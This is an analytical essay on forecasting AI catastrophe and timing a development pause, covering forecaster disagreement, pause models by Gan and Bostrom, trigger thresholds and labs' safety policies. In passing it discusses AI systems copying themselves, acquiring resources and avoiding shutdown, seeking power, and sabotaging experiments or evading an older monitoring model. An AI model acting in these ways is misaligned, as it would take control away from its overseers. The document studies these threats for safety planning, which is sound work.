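A question can also be useful because its answer would settle a disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute brought together 22 people with very different views of AI risk in spring 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

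Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions usually resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts most. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the 33 most promising into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose a few of those for about an hour's work each.

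Participants forecast the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The debate explained little of this small convergence. In the weeks after GPT-4 came out, six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the policy response to AI as their reason.

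The question that would most reduce disagreement between the camps was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from opposite camps only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

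The two camps' estimates mostly depended on different questions. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Seeing their own peers change their minds would influence both groups. AI's economic effects in the next few years, and progress in many AI abilities, mattered surprisingly little to either.

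The sceptics came from an earlier forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were far too late, especially the superforecasters', but people who never thought such progress had much bearing on extinction can accept the result without changing their forecasts of extinction risk much.

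The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much the answer to any question can be expected to change their estimates. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

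By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Deeper habits of thought seem to have mattered more to the disagreement than any failure to listen. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the example of the many species that died out after humans arrived.

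Single probabilities may also hide part of the disagreement. The sceptics' first forecasts ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, which looks more like ignorance than precise but conflicting knowledge. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests separating how confident people are that something will happen from whether it could. If you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, the two numbers for rolling a star are 1/6 and 4/6. Such a pair would show how much a forecaster doesn't know, though a lab would still need a rule for turning it into a decision.

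### A map of the whole argument

In a conditional tree, forecasters link an event to extinction without writing down the reasoning in between. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to map that reasoning. Its 2022 summary report, by Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier, Aryeh Englander and colleagues, builds on Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the hypotheses that AI safety researchers disagree about.

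The map starts with general views about intelligence and the possible routes to human-level AI. It continues with how quickly such systems might improve, whether training might give them aims of their own, whether safety research would help, and how people might lose control. Arrows link each hypothesis to the ones it affects. Somebody who expects sudden progress, for example, can trace how it would affect the chance of catching a misaligned system in time.

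The group built the map in software that can also run calculations on it. They planned to collect experts' probabilities for the separate hypotheses, combine them into probabilities of different outcomes, and then see how those would change if, say, a certain line of safety research succeeded. This would be more directly useful for decisions than the extinction score is, because people can choose which research to fund. The summary report gives the map's structure but leaves most of the probabilities for later. Because so many hypotheses are linked, experts would have to make a very large number of conditional forecasts, and the institute's participants found even individual ones hard.

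### Forecasting what a policy would do

A more direct approach is to ask forecasters what would happen with a policy and without it. Metaculus tried this in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. At a two-day workshop, about 20 forecasters and experts considered four scenarios for 2030, picked out developments that could lead to each, and forecast the effects of possible US policies and agreements between labs. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* reports that the probability of more than ten companies or governments being at the forefront of AI in 2030 differed by 17 percentage points (51% versus 68%) depending on whether certain hardware policies were in place.

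Only five or six people answered each question on average, so this is weak evidence about hardware policy. It also concerns an intermediate outcome, the number of developers. Having fewer developers might make an agreement easier, or might put dangerous power in fewer hands, and a government would need to forecast these effects too before choosing a policy.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

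Even a large group of excellent forecasters could mislead a government that asked the wrong question. In the conditional-trees study, experts put the probability of extinction at about 17% on average. Their estimate would rise to about 24% if developers tried to shut down an AI system that had sought power, and fall to about 10% if no such shutdown took place by 2050. The forecast is higher after a shutdown because the shutdown reveals that power-seeking systems exist, so the increase is not a reason to leave them running.

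The same thing can happen with a pause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems are dangerous. If they are, governments see accidents and have a 60% chance of pausing training, compared with 10% if the systems are safe. A pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20% if the systems are dangerous, and there is no risk if they are safe.

Governments then pause in 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25% of cases, and the systems are dangerous in 0.18 / 0.25 = 72% of those cases. The forecast of catastrophe given a pause is therefore 0.72 × 20% = 14.4%. Without a pause, the systems are dangerous in 16% of cases, so the forecast is 0.16 × 40% = 6.4%.

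| Risk of catastrophe | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast given what governments turn out to do | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| Estimate if the same choice were made in every case | 6% | 12% |

All four numbers are right, but a government that based its decision on the top row would refuse a pause that halves the risk. Leverage depends on the bottom row. The lab's table in the pause example doesn't have this problem because it uses the same 0.3 probability of misalignment for both options.

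The error can also make a policy look better than it is. Participants in the Metaculus workshop wrote a story about how a lasting pause might happen. Terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians, and the scandal persuades governments to act. In the same story, China is at least five years behind, and only four organisations can build the most advanced models. A forecaster who imagines a pause may also imagine these favourable circumstances and credit the pause with their effects.

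Will Aldred raised a related problem in a comment on the institute's summary of the trees study. An AI accident may show that the technology is dangerous, but it may also frighten people into dealing with the danger, so it isn't obvious that a forecast of extinction should rise. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered the question about the lockout, and that those experts might not expect a lockout to provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group would have become less worried after a series of accidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. Their forecast combined what the accidents would reveal with what people would do about them, and a government deciding how to respond needs to know each separately.

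Forecasters can separate them by answering more questions. In the pause example, they could estimate the risk with and without a pause for dangerous systems, do the same for safe ones, and weight the two sets of estimates by the 30% and 70%. This gives the bottom row of the table. It works only if they think of everything that affects both the chance of a pause and the outcome, including how far behind the rivals are.

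Alternatively, forecasters could imagine that a lottery decides whether governments pause, so that a pause would not be evidence about the danger. They would then estimate the right quantity, but nobody could check their forecasts directly against what happened, because governments don't decide by lottery.

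## Calculating when a pause helps most

A few mathematical models address when a government should start a pause and how long it should last by comparing what safety researchers could learn during the delay with the harm people face while they wait. A government can't work out either the timing or the length from a forecast that a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe.

### The value of a month

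The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers the period from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, two of the AI Futures Project's milestones. The project judges that a lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from one to the other, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way, meaning an irreversible loss of human control.

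Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet happened. Monthly hazards add up, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−H. A 75% chance of catastrophe therefore corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386.

The hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from operating the current AI system and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system, so it depends on how far the lab advances. A pause stops only the step hazard. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

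**monthly hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^−S**

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is how fast capability rises. Adding 0.693 to S halves the hazard. If the lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, it adds 0.086116 to S each month, and each month's addition cuts all later hazard by 8.3%.

Suppose the lab pauses for a short time d and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. Let w be the monthly hazard of standing still, A the total hazard still ahead, and m the rate at which the lab learns during the pause. The pause adds about w × d of exposure. It also adds m × d of knowledge, which multiplies every later hazard by e^−md, or about 1 − md, and so saves m × d × A. Subtracting the exposure from the saving and dividing by d gives:

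**value of a month's pause = m × A − w**

A short delay is worth taking if the saving exceeds the exposure. At the start of the period, the difference is 0.086116 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117. The saving is about 50 times the exposure because the first system is not very dangerous and nearly all the danger comes later.

A year's pause is worth less than twelve times the initial monthly value, because each month of learning removes a share of a hazard that earlier months have already reduced. The year is equivalent to 7.48 months at the initial value. It reduces the total hazard by 0.875 to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the learning rate to match the AI Futures Project's 40% figure for developers who must make a case for safety, so the model's 40% is not an independent estimate.

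### Why the value falls

The formulas in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* give these values for a pause that starts later:

| Month | Hazard ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. Three quarters of the danger lies in that half. By month 17 the lab is running a very dangerous system, and less than half of the original hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. The value of a month's pause reaches zero at month 15.9. If the lab moved its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause, it would learn 2.16 times as fast, and pausing would stay worthwhile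 until month 16.7.

These values assume that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard. If only a tenth of it were, the hazard of standing still at month 17 would be 0.037, and a pause would still be worth 0.020 a month.

Waiting could also be better if stronger systems make safety research more productive, or if knowledge gained on early systems doesn't apply to later ones. For a year's pause, Gan finds that neither matters much alone. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best start is still month 0. If half of the knowledge goes out of date along the way, the best start is month 2.1, but the gain over starting at month 0 is negligible. If both happen, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause cuts the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 if it starts at month 0. Starting nine months too early would therefore reduce the risk by about 3 points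 less, a much smaller loss than not pausing at all.

The best time to start a pause also depends on the length of the whole period. If development took 36 months at full speed, out-of-date knowledge alone would move the best start to month 21.3, though the gain over starting at once would be only about 1 point.

If safety research achieved nothing, m would be zero and the formula would give −w, so a pause would only add exposure. But the formula assumes the lab resumes at its old pace. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and a lab that used all its extra power after a pause would pass through the dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause at the start would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieved nothing. The same pause would raise the chance if it began after month 12.8.

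This is a weak reason to pause because it holds only if a fast advance is no more dangerous, per unit of capability, than a slow one. People who worry about a sudden jump after a pause think a fast advance is more dangerous.

### What a regulator could promise

A regulator may want to promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests a hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month, about 1.6% for each of three companies, and a deadline that allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late. Twelve months is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader halted.

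Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra 12. If safety research is less than 17.2 / 30 = 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline.

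Gan's own plan is to put all computing power into safety for a year and then develop at the original pace. By then the lab has four times as much computing power, so the original pace takes an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and the chance of catastrophe is then at most 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and the loss of services over five years would fall from 13% to 4.1%. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore greatly reduce the loss of services needed to keep the same promise.

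A ceiling may also rule out the start dates that would otherwise be best. If safety research improves, half the knowledge goes out of date, and the ceiling is a looser 0.15 a month, a lab that pauses for a year can keep both promises only by starting between months 13.5 and 15.8, even though starting at month 9.2 would give the lowest overall risk. A lab that pauses before that window learns too little to protect the final systems, and one that pauses after it has already broken the ceiling.

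If safety research is less productive than expected, a ceiling could increase the danger, because the lab would face a lower hazard but for much longer. At half the assumed productivity, a lab that slowed down to stay under the ceiling would miss the deadline, and the chance of catastrophe would rise by 6.6 percentage points. This assumes the full-speed risk stays at 75%. If weaker research also raised that risk to 93.5%, the same ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points. So people who agree that safety research is weak could still disagree about whether the ceiling helps.

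### Counting the people who die while waiting

Gan counts only deaths from an AI catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also counts people who die of other causes before AI can save them. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as x, the chance that it kills everyone, is below 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would then be more than 40.

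A planner who can wait has a better option, because safety research lowers the risk over time. Let p be the risk if the launch happened today, r the rate at which p falls, m₀ = 1/40 the yearly death rate before launch, and m₁ = 1/1,400 the death rate after a successful one. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy if:

**r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁**

The left side is the risk that a year's safety research removes. The right side is the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, less a small credit for the year of ordinary life. This has the same form as the value of a month's pause, but ordinary deaths take the place of exposure to a dangerous system. Setting the two sides equal shows when to stop waiting:

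**launch when p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and the launch threshold is 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that threshold.

The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, along with the threshold from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
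|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour short delays. When progress is slow, another year of waiting removes too little risk to be worthwhile, so the risk threshold for proceeding is high and the actual risk is often already below it. When progress is fast, the threshold is low, but the risk soon falls to that level. Long delays are best when progress is between these extremes or the starting risk is very high.

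The best delay depends more on values when progress is slow. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the basic version is zero. Discounting the future by 3% a year raises it to 29.1 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero, and adding moderate risk aversion makes it 4.4 years. When risk falls by 50% a year, the same changes keep the best delay between 3.2 and 3.9 years. The slow-progress results are therefore of little use to a planner who has not settled these questions of value.

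### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once researchers can study the finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. In a second version of his model, which starts some years before AGI, risk falls at 5% or 10% a year until a system is ready to launch. It then falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for one year, 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that.

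The first 3.6 months of a pause would cut the risk by 30%, and the following year would cut the remaining risk by a quarter. The next five years would cut what is left by 5% a year, or only 23% in total. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best length for a pause after it arrives is 1.3 years. In line with Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", a planner who could also speed up development before AGI would reach it as soon as possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

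A pause of 1.3 years ends exactly when the fast progress does. Many of the other best pauses also end at a point where Bostrom assumed that progress slows. The model gives a good explanation of why a pause should end when learning slows, but it can't predict when that will be.

Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause conflicts with the early pause that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* favours under its main assumptions. They differ partly because safety research speeds up sharply in only one of the two models, and partly because the models assume different risks during a pause. In Bostrom's model, an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can study the finished system without danger. In Gan's, a powerful system is dangerous to operate even while development has stopped. When Bostrom doubles the ordinary death rate during the pause, to 5% a year, the best pauses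 become modestly shorter. In Gan's model, pausing at month 17 carries a 17% chance of catastrophe in a single month.

When a lab should pause depends partly on how securely it can contain a system it has not released. A lab that can safely experiment on the system has a good reason to wait until it exists before pausing. But waiting that long is risky if the system might sabotage the experiments or copy itself elsewhere, as in *AI 2027*.

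In a further version, the planner does not know the starting risk but sees the results of safety tests. The best plan is then a rule instead of a fixed launch date, because being able to respond to the results has option value. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and does more safety work if it keeps failing.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A short pause might also become a permanent ban.

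Bostrom considers a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more of these dangers. A tightly enforced international ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent. But the leading developer's head start is only a few months, much less than the 1.3 years in the example above. A pause long enough to achieve most of the safety gains would probably require government involvement, which brings the risks Bostrom describes.

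### Objections to Bostrom's model

Many readers objected that the calculation leaves out future generations. Suppose a planner cared only about whether humanity survives, and put the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1% a year until a successful launch and zero afterwards. Using these figures in place of the two death rates, with safety progress of 10% a year, lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 0.9%. With a starting risk of 50%, this planner would wait nearly 38 years instead of 9.4. This planner and the original one agree on every fact about AI, so no measurement could settle their disagreement about when to launch.

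Bostrom replied that the view that counts only existing people is not the one he would endorse overall. He thinks that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that governments in practice give little weight to people who might exist in the distant future. One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and giving even a small weight to a very long future could change the best date considerably.

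Another objection is that the model allows very high risks. One critic pointed out that it counts a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it may leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. This defends the simplest version fairly well, but the later versions still allow large risks. With 10% yearly progress and moderate risk aversion, a planner who starts at a 50% risk launches when it falls to 20.6%.

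Others noted that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, or that people might preserve their brains for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer. In one test, he assumed that ordinary death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds once AGI is ready. The best pauses became longer, though not dramatically if people discount the future by 3% a year. But he gave no probability that such treatments will arrive, so he left them out of the main results.

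In the basic version of the calculation, the planner launches once the risk falls to a fixed level. Because the risk keeps falling, repeating the calculation every year would not postpone the launch forever, contrary to one reader's argument. In practice, people in power might still keep finding reasons to wait, as Bostrom acknowledges.

A critic of the surgery comparison objected that a planner would choose the launch date for everyone, unlike a patient, who decides for himself. People's interests also differ, since the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy. Bostrom accepts that no one controls the date and that different actors want different things. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

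### Models that favour speed or gradual adoption

Some economists reach nearly the opposite conclusion about technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster development can lower the total risk of a catastrophe, even if it raises the risk per year for a while, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Society also gets rich sooner, and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety.

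The argument for acceleration is about speeding up every sector equally, with exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the danger. A pause that stops capability research while safety research continues does not slow every sector equally, so the argument is not an objection to it. The argument does count against a slowdown in which nobody learns anything. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an example in which a rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power. If safety research is useless, that rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends more months with each dangerous system.

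Bostrom also summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, and separately Joshua Gans, ask how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the harms. According to Gans's summary, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the learning happens. Their regulator would adjust the pace as evidence came in, whereas Gans's regulator has to commit to a rule in advance, without knowing how well safety research works.

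How much a pause helps depends on how people find evidence of the dangers. If they can find it in a laboratory, they can keep learning during a pause. If they mostly find it by watching a system in use, a complete halt would also stop the learning, and slow adoption might be better.

### What a lab would have to measure

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. How precise that measurement needs to be depends on when the pause happens. A month's pause is worth taking if the learning rate is above w / A. At month 0 this threshold is 0.0017, a fiftieth of the assumed rate, so even very unproductive research would justify a pause if exposure were the only drawback. By month 15 the threshold is 0.049, more than half of the assumed rate. A lab considering a late pause therefore needs much better evidence that its safety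 research works than a lab considering an early one.

The starting risk affects how much a pause helps more than when it helps most. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe were 10% instead of 75%, and nothing else changed, A and w would shrink in the same proportion. The value of a month at the start would fall from 0.117 to 0.009, but the value of a month would still turn negative at month 15.9. A sceptic and a pessimist could therefore agree on when a pause would be most useful, even if the sceptic thought the gain too small to justify a year's delay. Agreement would be harder in Bostrom's model, where the number of people dying of other causes stays the same however dangerous AI is.

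Three other measurements would help to decide between an early pause and a late one. A lab could test how well safety knowledge carries over by applying the methods it developed on one system to the next and counting how many failures they still catch. It could test whether stronger systems make safety research more productive by having researchers do the same safety tasks with help from an older system and a newer one. It could separate state hazard from step hazard by recording whether serious incidents keep occurring while a system stays the same or cluster around the arrival of a new one. All three measurements rely on failures short of a catastrophe, so the lab would still have to assume that the chance of a catastrophe rises and falls with those failures.

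## Setting warning signs and triggers for action

A lab that has worked out when a pause would help most still has to notice when that time comes. It can prepare by choosing a signpost and a trigger. A signpost is something observable that shows whether the plan's assumptions still hold, and a trigger is the value of that signpost at which the lab will take an action it has planned in advance. In the leverage formula, a trigger mainly raises the chance that the actor carries out the better option, because people have already argued about the choice and prepared for it.

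### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army and described it in a 1993 report. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the plan's load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would force a major change of plan.
2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime.
3. Choose signposts that would show such a failure coming.
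4. Find shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose a lab plans to let its best model do research inside the company while an older model monitors it. Three load-bearing assumptions could fail:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches most sabotage | Share of deliberately planted sabotage that it catches | Train a better monitor | Keep staff able to do the work without the new model |
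| The nearest rival is six months behind | Gap between the two labs' best models on the same tests | Protect the model's weights from theft | Draft terms for a joint pause |
| The board would approve a pause | What directors say they would need to see | Brief them on the evidence | Let the head of safety stop a run alone |

Assumptions that nobody thought to write down are the hardest to find. Tabletop exercises can help, as when RAND's players found they were relying on an off switch the government might not have.

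### When to change policies on the Dutch coast

Assumption-based planning gives little help with the order in which to use several measures. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues addressed this in 2013 with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method they illustrated with water management in the Rhine delta. For each policy, the planner identifies the conditions under which it stops meeting its goals, called its tipping point, and uses scenarios to estimate a range of dates for reaching that point. The planner then works out which policies could take over and draws the possible sequences as a kind of metro map, where each line is a policy that ends at its tipping point and the stations are places to change lines. The plan consists of the actions to take now, the later options to keep open, and the signposts and triggers for switching.

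Dutch researchers had already used tipping points to study the country's flood defences, its drinking water and the port of Rotterdam. In 2010, Jaap Kwadijk and colleagues asked how much change each existing policy could take, rather than starting with a climate forecast. They found that climate change and rising seas were likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the country before they threatened the flood defences, so a planner who monitored only the dikes would probably have missed the earlier threat.

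In an invented example, a storm barrier stops being adequate once the sea has risen 60 cm, and a replacement takes 25 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 6 mm a year, the barrier lasts 100 years, and the government must start on the replacement after 75 years, when the rise has reached 45 cm. At 15 mm a year, the barrier lasts 40 years, and work must start after 15 years, at 22.5 cm. The tipping point is 60 cm in both cases, but the trigger for starting work is lower when the sea rises faster.

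After new research suggested that Antarctica might lose ice much faster than expected, the Dutch government started a research programme on sea level rise in 2019, without committing to new barriers. That seems a sensible response to an uncertain signal, since research is cheap compared with barriers and there was probably still time to build them later.

### Where a trigger has to be

AI capabilities can grow much faster than the sea rises, and they may grow by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount. Suppose some measure of dangerous capability doubles every four months, and a lab needs six months to put its response in place. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the lab has to act when the measure is at 2^−1.5, or about 35%, of the dangerous level. In general:

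**trigger / danger level = 2^(−(n + r) / d)**

Here n is the time it takes to notice that the measure has reached the trigger, r is the lead time from the trigger to the prepared action taking effect, and d is the doubling time.

| Months to notice | Months to respond | Doublings | Trigger, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 35% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| 0 | 18 | 4.5 | 4% |
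| 2 | 18 | 5 | 3% |

A response that takes 18 months must therefore start when the model has only about a twenty-third of the dangerous capability. Many people would not be convinced of the need to act at that level, which is an example of the Collingridge dilemma.

The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time falls to two months just after the measure reaches 35%, the lab has three months left instead of six, and by the time its response is ready the measure is 2.8 times the dangerous level. With a two-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be at 12.5% to give the lab six months.

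Trends in AI can change abruptly. OpenAI has published a measure of how badly 13 of its models predict unseen computer code, which falls as models improve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, models would reach a limit in less than two months that the old trend had put a year away.

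It also takes time to notice that a threshold has been crossed, especially for outsiders. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks after 15 July, enough time for the hypothetical measure to almost double.

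### False alarms and misses

An early trigger leaves more time to act but is more likely to be a false alarm, because the trend may flatten out before it reaches the danger level. Suppose that after each doubling there is a 90% chance of another. A measure at 35% of the danger level then has an 85% chance of reaching it, while one at 4% has a 62% chance. A lab that cuts its response time from 18 months to six can therefore use the later trigger, which reduces its share of false alarms from 38% to 15% without any improvement in its tests.

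Tests are also sometimes wrong. In the pause example, pausing an aligned model loses 20 points and failing to pause a misaligned one loses 60. Suppose the lab's test gives each model a suspicion score, and the lab must choose the score that triggers a pause. A low trigger flags 95% of misaligned models and 40% of aligned ones, a medium trigger flags 80% and 10%, and a high trigger flags 50% and 1%. The table gives the expected regret of each trigger for three starting probabilities of misalignment.

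| Trigger | Regret at 0.05 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.8 | 6.5 | **5.5** |
| Medium | 2.5 | **5.0** | 7.0 |
| High | **1.7** | 9.1 | 15.1 |

With the medium trigger and a starting probability of 0.3, misses contribute 0.3 × 0.2 × 60 = 3.6 and false alarms contribute 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4, for a total of 5. Each trigger is best for one of the three starting probabilities, so colleagues who disagree about how likely the danger is will also disagree about where to put the trigger, even if they agree on how accurate the test is and how bad each mistake would be.

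Using several triggers, with less disruptive actions at the early ones, can reduce the conflict. A lab might start building a monitoring system that takes 18 months to complete when the measure reaches 4% of the danger level, and pause only when it reaches 35%. If the trend flattens out before then, the lab has wasted some engineering work but has not paused unnecessarily.

### What the labs have promised

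AI companies do this kind of planning in their frontier safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that helps with biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. The AI research thresholds are the most relevant to timing, because AI that crosses one could shorten the doubling time that every other trigger depends on.

| Policy | Threshold for AI research | Promised action |
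|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | AI dramatically accelerates progress | Make a more comprehensive case about the risks in its public risk reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Meet a set standard of security |
| OpenAI, same policy, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
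| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past, or a model can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Increase security and review the case for safety before release or large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold triggers the firmest action, but it comes very late. It is reached when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it used to. At that speed, a safeguard that takes six months to build would arrive after as much progress as once took two and a half years. OpenAI's "High" threshold gives more warning but leads only to better security.

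Google DeepMind planned for lead time from the first version of its framework, in 2024. It aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. Its early warning tests were meant to leave a safety buffer, so that a model would not reach a dangerous capability before the next round. The hypothetical measure takes more than three months to double, but it would double more than five times in that period if progress became seven times as fast.

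From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their capabilities. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to commit itself while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping on its own would not help anyone. The company also said that the science of testing was too ambiguous to make a clear public case for danger, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. The new policy still envisaged a delay if Anthropic judged both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

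The argument about competitors is reasonable if a pause would only give the lead to a less careful lab, which depends on how rivals would respond. But ambiguous tests are a poor reason to drop a trigger, because planners should expect ambiguous results when a trigger is early enough to be useful. The change also shows how weak this kind of promise is, since Anthropic could revise it before having to give up any computing time.

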